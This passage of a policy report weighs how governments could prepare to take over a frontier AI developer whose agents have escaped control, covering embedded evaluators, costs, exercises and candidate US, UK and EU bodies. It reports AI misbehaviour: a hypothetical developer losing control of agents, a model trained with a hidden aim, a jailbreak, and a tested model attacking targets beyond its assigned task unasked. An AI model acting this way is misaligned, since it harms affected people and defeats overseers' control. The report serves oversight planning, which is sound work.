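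Contracts can help, though they can't force an American to keep working. The law could require developers to name the employees who understand each critical system and pay them extra to be on call for 90 days after a takeover. Anyone who resigned would still have to hand over passwords and answer questions. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A federal law could bar other developers from recruiting the named employees for 30 days. That would limit these employees' choices for the public's benefit, so the authority should pay them for the whole period, even if they resign.

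The authority also needs to limit what a hostile employee could do. It takes away everyone's administrator accounts in the first hours, so employees would mostly explain the systems while the authority's engineers make the changes. A second engineer should check any instruction that could delete data or open a connection to the internet.

### Evaluators inside the company

The other remedy is to have outsiders learn the systems before anything goes wrong. Anthropic committed to something close to this in September 2026. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it said it would admit evaluators from several organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Dario Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that OpenAI's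 evaluators would have "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they would have editorial independence.

The companies and the evaluators then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that both companies were still seeking strict control over this on 5 October because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI says it did not seek approval over whole reports.

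On 15 October, Anthropic announced its first arrangement to give independent evaluators employee-level access, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people from METR received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish without permission, but Anthropic may remove certain confidential material. Organisations with the lowest level of access, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's consent to publish.

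These limits mattered almost at once. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say so and describe what was missing, and it had still seen the evidence itself. METR had spent 11 weeks on the investigation, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, but a takeover team would have only hours to find its way around the same company.

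On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

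OpenAI has not yet delivered the access Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators cannot read staff's internal messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee the company has not approved. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also dismissed three safety employees before the announcement. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so a developer can remove the person outsiders depend on.

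Team size is another problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* describes a hypothetical system with 10 to 12 government examiners at each large developer. But evaluators study models and safety practices, so even a larger team would not necessarily know how to replace a signing key.

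The resolution authority should therefore have its own small team based at the developer, with a legal right of access and engineers who rehearse on the developer's systems. It should not use METR or Apollo for this work, because employees might stop speaking freely to evaluators whose notes could help the government seize the company, and because a developer could end a voluntary arrangement at any time.

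### What readiness would cost

The estimate below is original analysis and assumes that the authority keeps 20 posts staffed day and night, covering the technical tasks already described. Each post needs 168 hours of work a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for leave, illness and training. Twenty posts therefore need about 100 people. An employee costs $300,000 a year in the low case and $600,000 in the high case, including benefits and equipment. A rented processor costs $3 an hour. The amounts for buildings and standby contracts are guesses.

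| Yearly cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| 20 posts staffed day and night | 100 people, $30 million | 100 people, $60 million |
| Model testers and investigators | 40 people, $12 million | 120 people, $72 million |
| Lawyers, contract managers and administrators | 20 people, $6 million | 60 people, $36 million |
| Secure offices and an isolated test site | $20 million | $80 million |
| Processors for tests and exercises | 1,000 processors, $26 million | 5,000 processors, $131 million |
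| Standby contracts with companies and laboratories | $10 million | $40 million |
| Total | $104 million | $419 million |

The low case would use up the roughly $100 million a year that Khan estimates a draft House bill implies for CAISI, which would also need that money for its ordinary work. Even the high case is less than the $485 million the FDIC budgets for receivership work. Staff cost more than processors in both cases, which fits Khan's view that scarce experts and classified computing sites are the main constraints at CAISI. An authority could save money by sharing testers and processors with a body like CAISI, as long as the people who certify a loss of control don't also run the takeover.

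### Keeping one developer running for 90 days

Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 is a better basis for this estimate than Calder's invented accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Most of the rest went on training and research.

In the low case, the authority stops training, postpones payment for idle machines and serves customers at the first-half rate. That costs $1.2 billion over 90 days. Wages would add about $500 million, assuming 4,000 employees who each cost $500,000 a year in cash. Retention pay would add another $75 million, bringing the total to about $1.8 billion.

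The high case assumes everything keeps running at a more recent level of spending. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, which implies costs of about $15 billion for the quarter. Ninety days at that rate, plus $375 million in retention pay, also comes to about $15 billion. The first-half figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* imply about $8.4 billion for 90 days, so an estimate based on last year's accounts could be badly out of date.

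These costs don't account for income, and customers would still pay for services the authority kept open. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, almost nine times the high case, so the government would mainly need to make sure the authority could use the company's bank accounts on the first day. A developer with little cash would need the Treasury credit line. Costs could also grow quickly. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the machines, or about $25 billion every 90 days.

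### An exercise programme

The yearly exercises at each developer would be enough to practise individual tasks, but the authority should also rehearse a whole takeover every two or three years, with the private firms and laboratories taking part. The pass marks below are original proposals, and several use the time limits already suggested for a real takeover.

| Exercise | What observers measure | Pass mark |
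|---|---|---|
| An unannounced call at 3 a.m. on a Sunday | People ready to start within two hours | One for at least 18 of the 20 posts |
| Replacing administrator accounts while half the developer's experts are absent | Time taken and services broken by mistake | 6 hours, with the hospital service still running |
| Finding copies of a harmless model that observers have hidden | Share found | All within 3 days |
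| Rebuilding a hospital service on spare machines | Time until a test hospital can use it | 24 hours |
| Judging models, some of which observers have trained to misbehave | Dangerous models passed and safe ones failed | No dangerous model passed |
| Using the credit line | Time until a supplier and the payroll company receive money | One business day |

The test of model judgement has a precedent. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. An authority could repeat this exercise each year with new models. It should also record how many safe models the testers reject, because a team could otherwise pass by rejecting every model.

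Observers should also count how often the authority's engineers have to ask the developer's employees for help, and record which questions only those employees can answer. If only two people at Calder know how to restart the login system, the authority can have them write instructions and train a third. The team should then repeat the exercise without help from those two people.

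## US bodies that could take the role

No US agency could run those exercises today without the developer's consent, because none has the legal right to enter the developer's offices and replace its passwords. Several agencies have part of what the job needs. The FDIC knows how to take over a company, the Commerce Department has already stopped two frontier models, and the Energy Department owns guarded laboratories. Of these bodies, only the FDIC is a resolution authority, and its powers cover only financial firms.

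### Seven tests

The tests below are original analysis, drawn from the bank authorities and the tasks at Calder. A suitable body would have:

- binding legal power over a whole company, not only over one model or transaction
- technical staff who can replace signing keys, trace stray weights and test models
- secure facilities for sealed weights and dangerous tests
- stable money that does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress
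- independence from the White House and from developers
- the ability to act within hours
- no conflicting mission, such as promoting the industry or using the model itself

Any US body will struggle to stay independent now that the president can dismiss most agency heads at will. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency to another. The paper is right about who can be dismissed, but agencies still differ in how independent they are in practice. For example, a laboratory scientist employed by a university is less exposed to White House pressure than an official who works in the White House.

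### CAISSI

CAISI is the obvious candidate for the technical work because it already tests frontier models, but by late 2026 it was in poor condition. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has filled in since. CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

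In October CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

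Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Both may be right, but the critics' worry matters more for a takeover, because a judge would have to rely on CAISSI's finding that a developer had lost control, and the developer's lawyers would ask whether the White House had written it.

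CAISI can't order a developer to do anything, and it is far too small. At $300,000 a person, the low figure in the earlier cost estimate, its whole budget would pay for 33 people and nothing else, while the cheapest version of a takeover authority needs 160 people.

### How the Commerce Department stopped two models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive technology. It has already used that power against a frontier developer. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order that barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 was the public version of the model, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, offered to fewer customers.

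Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter, signed by the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models kept working.

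The government appears to have acted because someone found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) attributes the warning to Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency. Some reports say officials feared that a group linked to China might use the technique, but this claim rests on anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

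Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the jailbreak technique had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company supports a government power to block unsafe models, but only under a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

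On 26 June a second letter let selected organisations use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and disclose malicious use. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), although no American law required such approval.

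The order's legal basis was weak. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown explains that Commerce relied on a power over emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the court may have little to decide because the order has been withdrawn.

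This episode is the best American evidence of how fast the government can stop a model. The order needed only one official's signature, and Anthropic complied within hours. But the order depended entirely on Anthropic's cooperation and would have had no effect on agents the company could not control. It also included no plan for customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies whose software called the models automatically might lose service.

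The mistake that would do the most harm in a takeover was shutting out Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks. If the same rule applied at Calder, the authority might lose the engineers who know how to restart the login system. BIS has licensing officers and investigators, but nobody who could replace those engineers.

### Energy, Defense and Homeland Security

The Energy Department's laboratories give it a strong case on facilities and staff. The department has also made private companies keep a service running. Under the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order a power plant to operate during an emergency. Since May 2025 the department has used this power to keep open coal plants whose owners planned to close them. It has repeatedly renewed the 90-day orders, and critics deny that any emergency exists. A resolution authority's temporary powers could be prolonged in the same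 way.

No such power covers AI developers. Thomas adds that the Department of Energy lacks a regulatory culture and would see every question in terms of energy. The department also works with companies it might have to take over, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are partners in its Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research.

The Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects military networks, have skilled staff on duty at all hours. They can also call on research centres that work mainly for the government, as a civilian authority could. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) names several with secure sites and experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres don't depend on developers for money because their contracts restrict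 outside work.

But the military is a customer for the model it would guard. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, notes that the June export controls came after this dispute. Nobody has shown that the two were connected, but the owners of a seized developer would have some reason to suspect that the seizure was a punishment.

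The Department of Homeland Security knows more about directing a private company during an emergency. Its Coast Guard can direct the responsible company's clean-up after a major oil spill at sea. During the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, BP kept its management and paid for the work while a Coast Guard admiral led the national response. That arrangement would suit Calder if its managers cooperated.

The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps companies after break-ins and already works with hospitals and power companies. However, its emergency directives bind only civilian federal agencies, so it could not order Calder to shut down a server. It also lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025.

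### The Federal Trade Commission, Treasury and the FDIC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. In fraud cases, it regularly asks a judge to freeze a company's assets and appoint a receiver to take control from the owners, sometimes before the company knows about the case. The FTC has also made companies delete models. A 2021 settlement required the photo app Everalbum to destroy face-recognition models built with customers' pictures.

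To use this route at Calder, the FTC would have to show that the company had probably broken the law, for example by misleading customers about its security. Losing control of an agent is not itself an offence under the FTC's main statute. A judge might well refuse to hand a leading AI developer to a receiver on an untested theory. The receivers in these cases are also usually lawyers or accountants. Thomas also thinks the FTC has too much political baggage. Its chairman helps lead the White House's AI task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

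The Treasury could supply the credit line, and it already makes the final decision under Title II. It also enforces financial sanctions and chairs the committee that reviews foreign investments. But it has few people who understand frontier models. If it both lent to the company and controlled it, it might restart a dangerous model early to get its money back. The Treasury's claim on the profits of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shows how strong that incentive can be.

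The FDIC has more experience running seized companies than any other agency, but no experience securing model weights. The 2025 cuts also left it with a much smaller staff, which it would have to split if it took over an AI developer during a banking panic. Congress could change the FDIC's powers, but it would also need to find another source of money, because the Deposit Insurance Fund exists to protect depositors. The FDIC would be more useful lending specialists to a separate AI authority than acting as the authority itself.

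### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee to oversee the work, according to iDNES.cz. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

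Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the vice-chairmen come from the FTC, the Defense Department and the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

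The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its 120 days end on 12 February 2027 if counted from that date, or on 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement. After an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. But the first formal meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

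One vice-chairman, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, is building a system for developers to report break-ins, jailbreaks and other problems. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also raises the question whether the law should require such reports. An AI resolution authority would benefit from this system, provided its own duty desk received the reports.

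The Force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an outside auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December, and the companies are to announce by then how they will stop models from reaching other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January, and the board committees aim to have met by that date. Auditors who already know these controls could save a takeover team time, though they would work for the developer.

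The Force is not a resolution authority, and its charter could not make it one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised it for lacking a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Her criticism is right about takeovers, because a presidential task force can't give itself power over a company's property. The Force is also a poor fit for the role because an intelligence chief is the wrong person to control a seized model, and because one of its stated aims is to keep America ahead in AI.

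### The candidates compared

The ratings below are judgements of each body as it was in December 2026 and do not account for changes Congress could make. "Partly" under legal power means the body can restrict a developer but not run it.

| Candidate | Legal power | Technical staff | Secure sites | Stable money | Independence | Speed | No conflicting mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
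| BIS | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Energy and its laboratories | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Defense and the NSA | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Homeland Security and CISA | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| FTC | Only through a court | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Treasury | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
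| FDIC | Financial firms only | No | No | For bank failures only | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |

The Energy Department and the FDIC have complementary strengths, but neither has legal authority over Calder. The Energy Department has a secure place to store the weights and some of the people needed to examine them, and the FDIC knows how to run a company it has just taken over.

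### What the president could do without a new law

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to seize Calder would therefore need a statute that allowed it.

Officials would look first to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies accept defence-related orders and fill them ahead of other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and demand information. At Calder, the government might use the Act to make a cloud company reserve computers for hospitals. But the Act doesn't let officials replace directors or run a company. It originally let the government requisition property, but Congress let that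 power lapse in 1953. Most of the rest also expires unless Congress renews it.

In February 2026, according to press reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models without its usual limits. He chose the supply-chain label instead, so how far the Act reaches was not tested.

The Selective Service Act of 1948 comes closer to authorizing a takeover. It lets the president order goods for the armed forces and, if a manufacturer refuses to supply them, seize and run its factory. But the power covers "articles or materials", which may not include an AI service. It is also meant to secure production, whereas the first job at Calder would be to stop the agents.

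The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, and forbid transactions involving it, to deal with a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. A foreign government's theft of Calder's weights might qualify, but an accident with Calder's own agents probably would not. Freezing Calder's accounts could also stop it from paying the suppliers that keep the hospital service running.

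Courts have sometimes read the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 narrowly. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok, partly because the Act exempts "informational materials", and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that it does not authorise tariffs. Judges are therefore unlikely to find that it lets the government manage companies, a power it does not mention.

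Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued on 2 June 2026, deals with models before release. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it sets up a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The scheme is voluntary, and developers that take part are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to selected partners. CBS News reported that the White House had finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Early access would help an authority learn about a model, but the order does not give anyone control of the developer.

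### Proposals for new bodies

Officials and developers responded to June's improvised controls by proposing more systematic ones. In July, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that Bessent had helped draw up a plan for an independent AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under SEC supervision. Hassabis's proposal for a standards body, published the same week, used the same model.

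Thomas describes how an AI version might operate. Every company with a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would have to join. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, and a charge on computing suppliers would fund the body. It would write rules, test models and audit developers, while a government supervisor would approve the rules and could suspend a model or impose large fines. Thomas would build that supervisor out of CAISSI's testing staff and leave CAISSI's standards work where it is.

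The main attraction of such a body is that it could pay engineers more than the government does. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, and he doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. A takeover authority would face the same limit on pay, so it could sensibly borrow engineers from the body. But the body should not help decide whether to seize Calder, because developers would elect part of its board and Calder's rivals should have no say in that decision.

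Finance offers another reason to keep the jobs apart. When a brokerage firm fails, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which Congress created in 1970, asks a court to appoint a trustee who returns customers' assets and closes the firm. FINRA does not take the firm over. An AI regulator modeled on FINRA would still need a counterpart to SIPC, and neither Bessent's plan, as reported, nor Thomas's design includes one.

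OpenAI's June blueprint would make CAISSI permanent and give it more money, better hiring rules and access to classified computers. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. Once CAISSI had enough staff, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. This would produce a better-equipped tester, which any takeover system needs, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

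*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that the government set minimum safety standards and have its own examiners inspect each large developer, as the Federal Reserve does at the biggest banks. If the standards failed to anticipate a danger, senior officials named in the law could order a developer to halt training, stop using a model internally or recall one from the market.

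Under ARI's plan, such an order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. If it did, the order would continue while the judge considered it, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If the judge did not rule in time, the developer would win, which is the opposite of the Title II rule.

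ARI's order would be a good legal basis for the temporary hold at Calder, and an extended order could keep a model switched off for longer. But the order would not let officials take custody of the weights or run the hospital service, and Calder's managers would remain in charge of carrying it out. The regulator ARI has designed would have a valuable emergency power, but it would not be a resolution authority.

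### Three ways to build the authority

The designs below are original analysis, and all of them need an act of Congress. The Congress elected in November 2026 begins on 3 January 2027, so sponsors of unfinished AI bills will have to reintroduce them. The Super Intelligence Force's report should reach Trump about a month later, early enough to influence the new bills.

#### One existing agency

Congress could give the whole job to the Energy Department. This would be the quickest design to implement, because the department already has the buildings and staff of its laboratories. One cabinet secretary would be responsible for the result. New staff could join an organisation that already knows how to keep dangerous material safe.

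The argument against the department is that taking over AI developers would always be a minor part of its work. The FDIC neglected its preparations for Title II for years, even though handling failed companies is one of its main jobs. A department responsible for nuclear weapons would have even more reason to postpone an exercise for an event that might never happen. Its secretary would also have to investigate developers that the department wants to keep as research partners.

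#### A new corporation on the FDIC model

Congress could give a new public corporation a receiver's powers, its own pay scale and income from a levy, without having to fit these around an older agency's practices. Its only mission would be resolution, so preparing for takeovers would be the staff's everyday work. This is the only design that could meet most of the seven tests from the start.

Thomas warns that a new agency could take years to set up, but Congress shortened that wait in August 1989, when it created the Resolution Trust Corporation to deal with failed savings institutions. It had the FDIC manage the corporation at first, which let work start immediately. By the end of 1995, the corporation had resolved 747 institutions. An AI corporation could begin the same way, with lawyers from the FDIC and engineers from the national laboratories.

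The more serious problem is that an AI corporation might go a decade without a case, whereas the Resolution Trust Corporation had hundreds of failed institutions to handle from the start. Inspections and exercises may not be enough to keep engineers who could earn several times as much at a developer. A separate corporation would also be less independent than it looked, because a president could dismiss its head.

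#### A split between three bodies

Congress could instead divide the work among existing bodies. CAISSI would certify that a developer had lost control, the homeland security secretary would command the takeover, and the national laboratories would operate the systems with help from FDIC specialists. Each body would do something close to its present work. Separating certification from the takeover would make it harder for a president to invent a reason for seizing a company. Dividing the work would also cost less than creating a new corporation, because the testers and laboratories would have other work between takeovers.

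The weakness of this arrangement is the number of handovers. The FDIC's two resolution divisions obstructed each other in 2023 even though they had the same chairman. At Calder, testers from one department would have to brief a secretary from another while engineers from a third waited for permission to disable an account. Nobody else could begin until CAISSI made its finding. The law would have to name one commander whom all three teams must obey, and let that person act if CAISSI delayed.

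Splitting the role also depends on each body being reliable, and CAISSI would need a permanent director, far more money and protection from White House editing before a court should trust its findings. Officials could start practising before Congress acts. With a developer's consent, CAISSI, Homeland Security and a laboratory could spend a weekend simulating its takeover, and the delays they recorded would help Congress decide whether three bodies can share the role.

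## UK and EU bodies that could take the role

The British government funds a much larger model-testing body than the United States does, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce binding rules on frontier models, a power the United States lacks. But neither Britain nor the EU could take over a developer like Calder, and most of the developers they would worry about are American.

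### What UK AISI can and can't do

UK AISI tests frontier models before release and researches ways to control them. A minister told the House of Lords that one of AISI's priorities was to track abilities that could help AI evade human control (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Its partners include the Home Office, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, many from AI developers and universities.

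The Associated Press's one-eighth ratio, carried by ABC News, implies a British budget of roughly £60 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, gives about £66 million a year and says the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025. At the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £66 million is $89 million, which makes the ratio closer to one-ninth. The difference may arise because £240 million spread over four years is £60 million a year.

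The October 2026 Budget added another £120 million. If UK AISI spends that over three years, it will have about £106 million a year, or 14 times CAISSI's budget. Its present budget is below the $104 million estimated earlier for the cheapest version of a takeover authority, and it needs that money for testing and research.

In summer 2026, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. According to The Next Web, Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs by tampering with software the targets relied on, although nobody had asked it to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 per cent. A testing body could use results like these to decide, before an incident, which systems are capable of severe harm.

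But UK AISI needed OpenAI's permission to run the test. It has no statutory power, and developers deal with it voluntarily, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. In September, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testers had finished, as TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports. The British government negotiated to keep its access, and by 12 October UK AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Calder's managers could therefore refuse to give UK AISI access to their logs.

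UK AISI is also a team inside the government, with no legal identity of its own. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked it to publish a letter it had sent him about the growing risks. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee it. Direct access to the Prime Minister is valuable, but it raises the same doubts about independence as CAISSI's ties to the White House.

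### What British ministers could do now

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers something close to a takeover power. It applies when someone gains control of a company or asset, for example by buying more than a quarter of a company's shares. If the deal threatens national security, ministers can block it, undo it or attach conditions. They can also appoint someone to run or supervise the company's activities. In 2022 ministers used the Act to make Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, sell most of its stake in a Welsh factory.

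That appointed manager would resemble a conservator, but Calder's owners have controlled the company for years, so there is no deal to review. The Act also covers software and trade secrets, so ministers could intervene if another company bought Calder's weights. They probably couldn't intervene after a theft, because a thief gains no legal right to the weights. The Act would be most useful at the end of a takeover, when ministers could use it to reject an unsafe buyer.

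Ministers could also use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens security. These regulations can requisition or destroy property. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. AI agents breaking into two companies would probably not meet this test, though a long failure of hospital systems might. Ministers didn't use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they would probably hesitate to use them against one company.

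Parliament could instead pass a new law over a weekend, as it did for British Steel. The company's Chinese owner was preparing to close its blast furnaces in Scunthorpe, so both Houses met specially on Saturday 12 April 2025 and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. The Act lets a minister order a steel company to keep its plant running and take control of the plant if it refuses. The owner kept its shares. This is a precedent for taking control of a solvent AI developer, but officials had known for weeks that the furnaces were at risk, and experienced workers were already there to run them. Even if Parliament gave a minister control of Calder by Sunday night, there wouldn't be time to train a team to replace Calder's signing keys.

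A standing law would be better, and Britain already has a model outside banking. In special administration, a court can appoint an administrator whose main duty is to keep an essential service running. The energy supplier Bulb went through this after running out of money in 2021, and its customers kept their gas and electricity. For water companies, the court can also appoint an administrator when a company seriously breaches its main duties, even if it is solvent. Parliament could adapt that provision for a developer that has lost control of its agents.

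### Calls in Parliament for new powers

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator on 14 September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), mostly concerns discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI. According to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor's *AI & Human Rights* (2026), the proposed regulator could test systems before release and withdraw risky ones, but one body covering every industry might lack specialist knowledge. That objection is fair for a general regulator but much weaker for a takeover authority, which would deal with only a handful of similar companies. At least 13 British regulators already have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, but none specialises in it.

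In November, the government replied that it would keep the existing rules under review, but it did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal basis for UK AISI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. In an earlier reply to a different committee, the government had said it planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

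A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has made proposals that are more relevant to takeovers. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, includes a section on the "power to stop" and calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the bill would create a regulator that could demand independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training, prohibit a model's deployment and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, UK AISI would supply the evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits.

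This is a sensible division of work, and a takeover law could keep it. But if a regulator suspended Calder's service, the hospitals would be left without software and Calder's managers would still be in charge of the servers. The committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a power to halt unsafe development, but it doesn't mention that nobody would be there to run the company afterwards.

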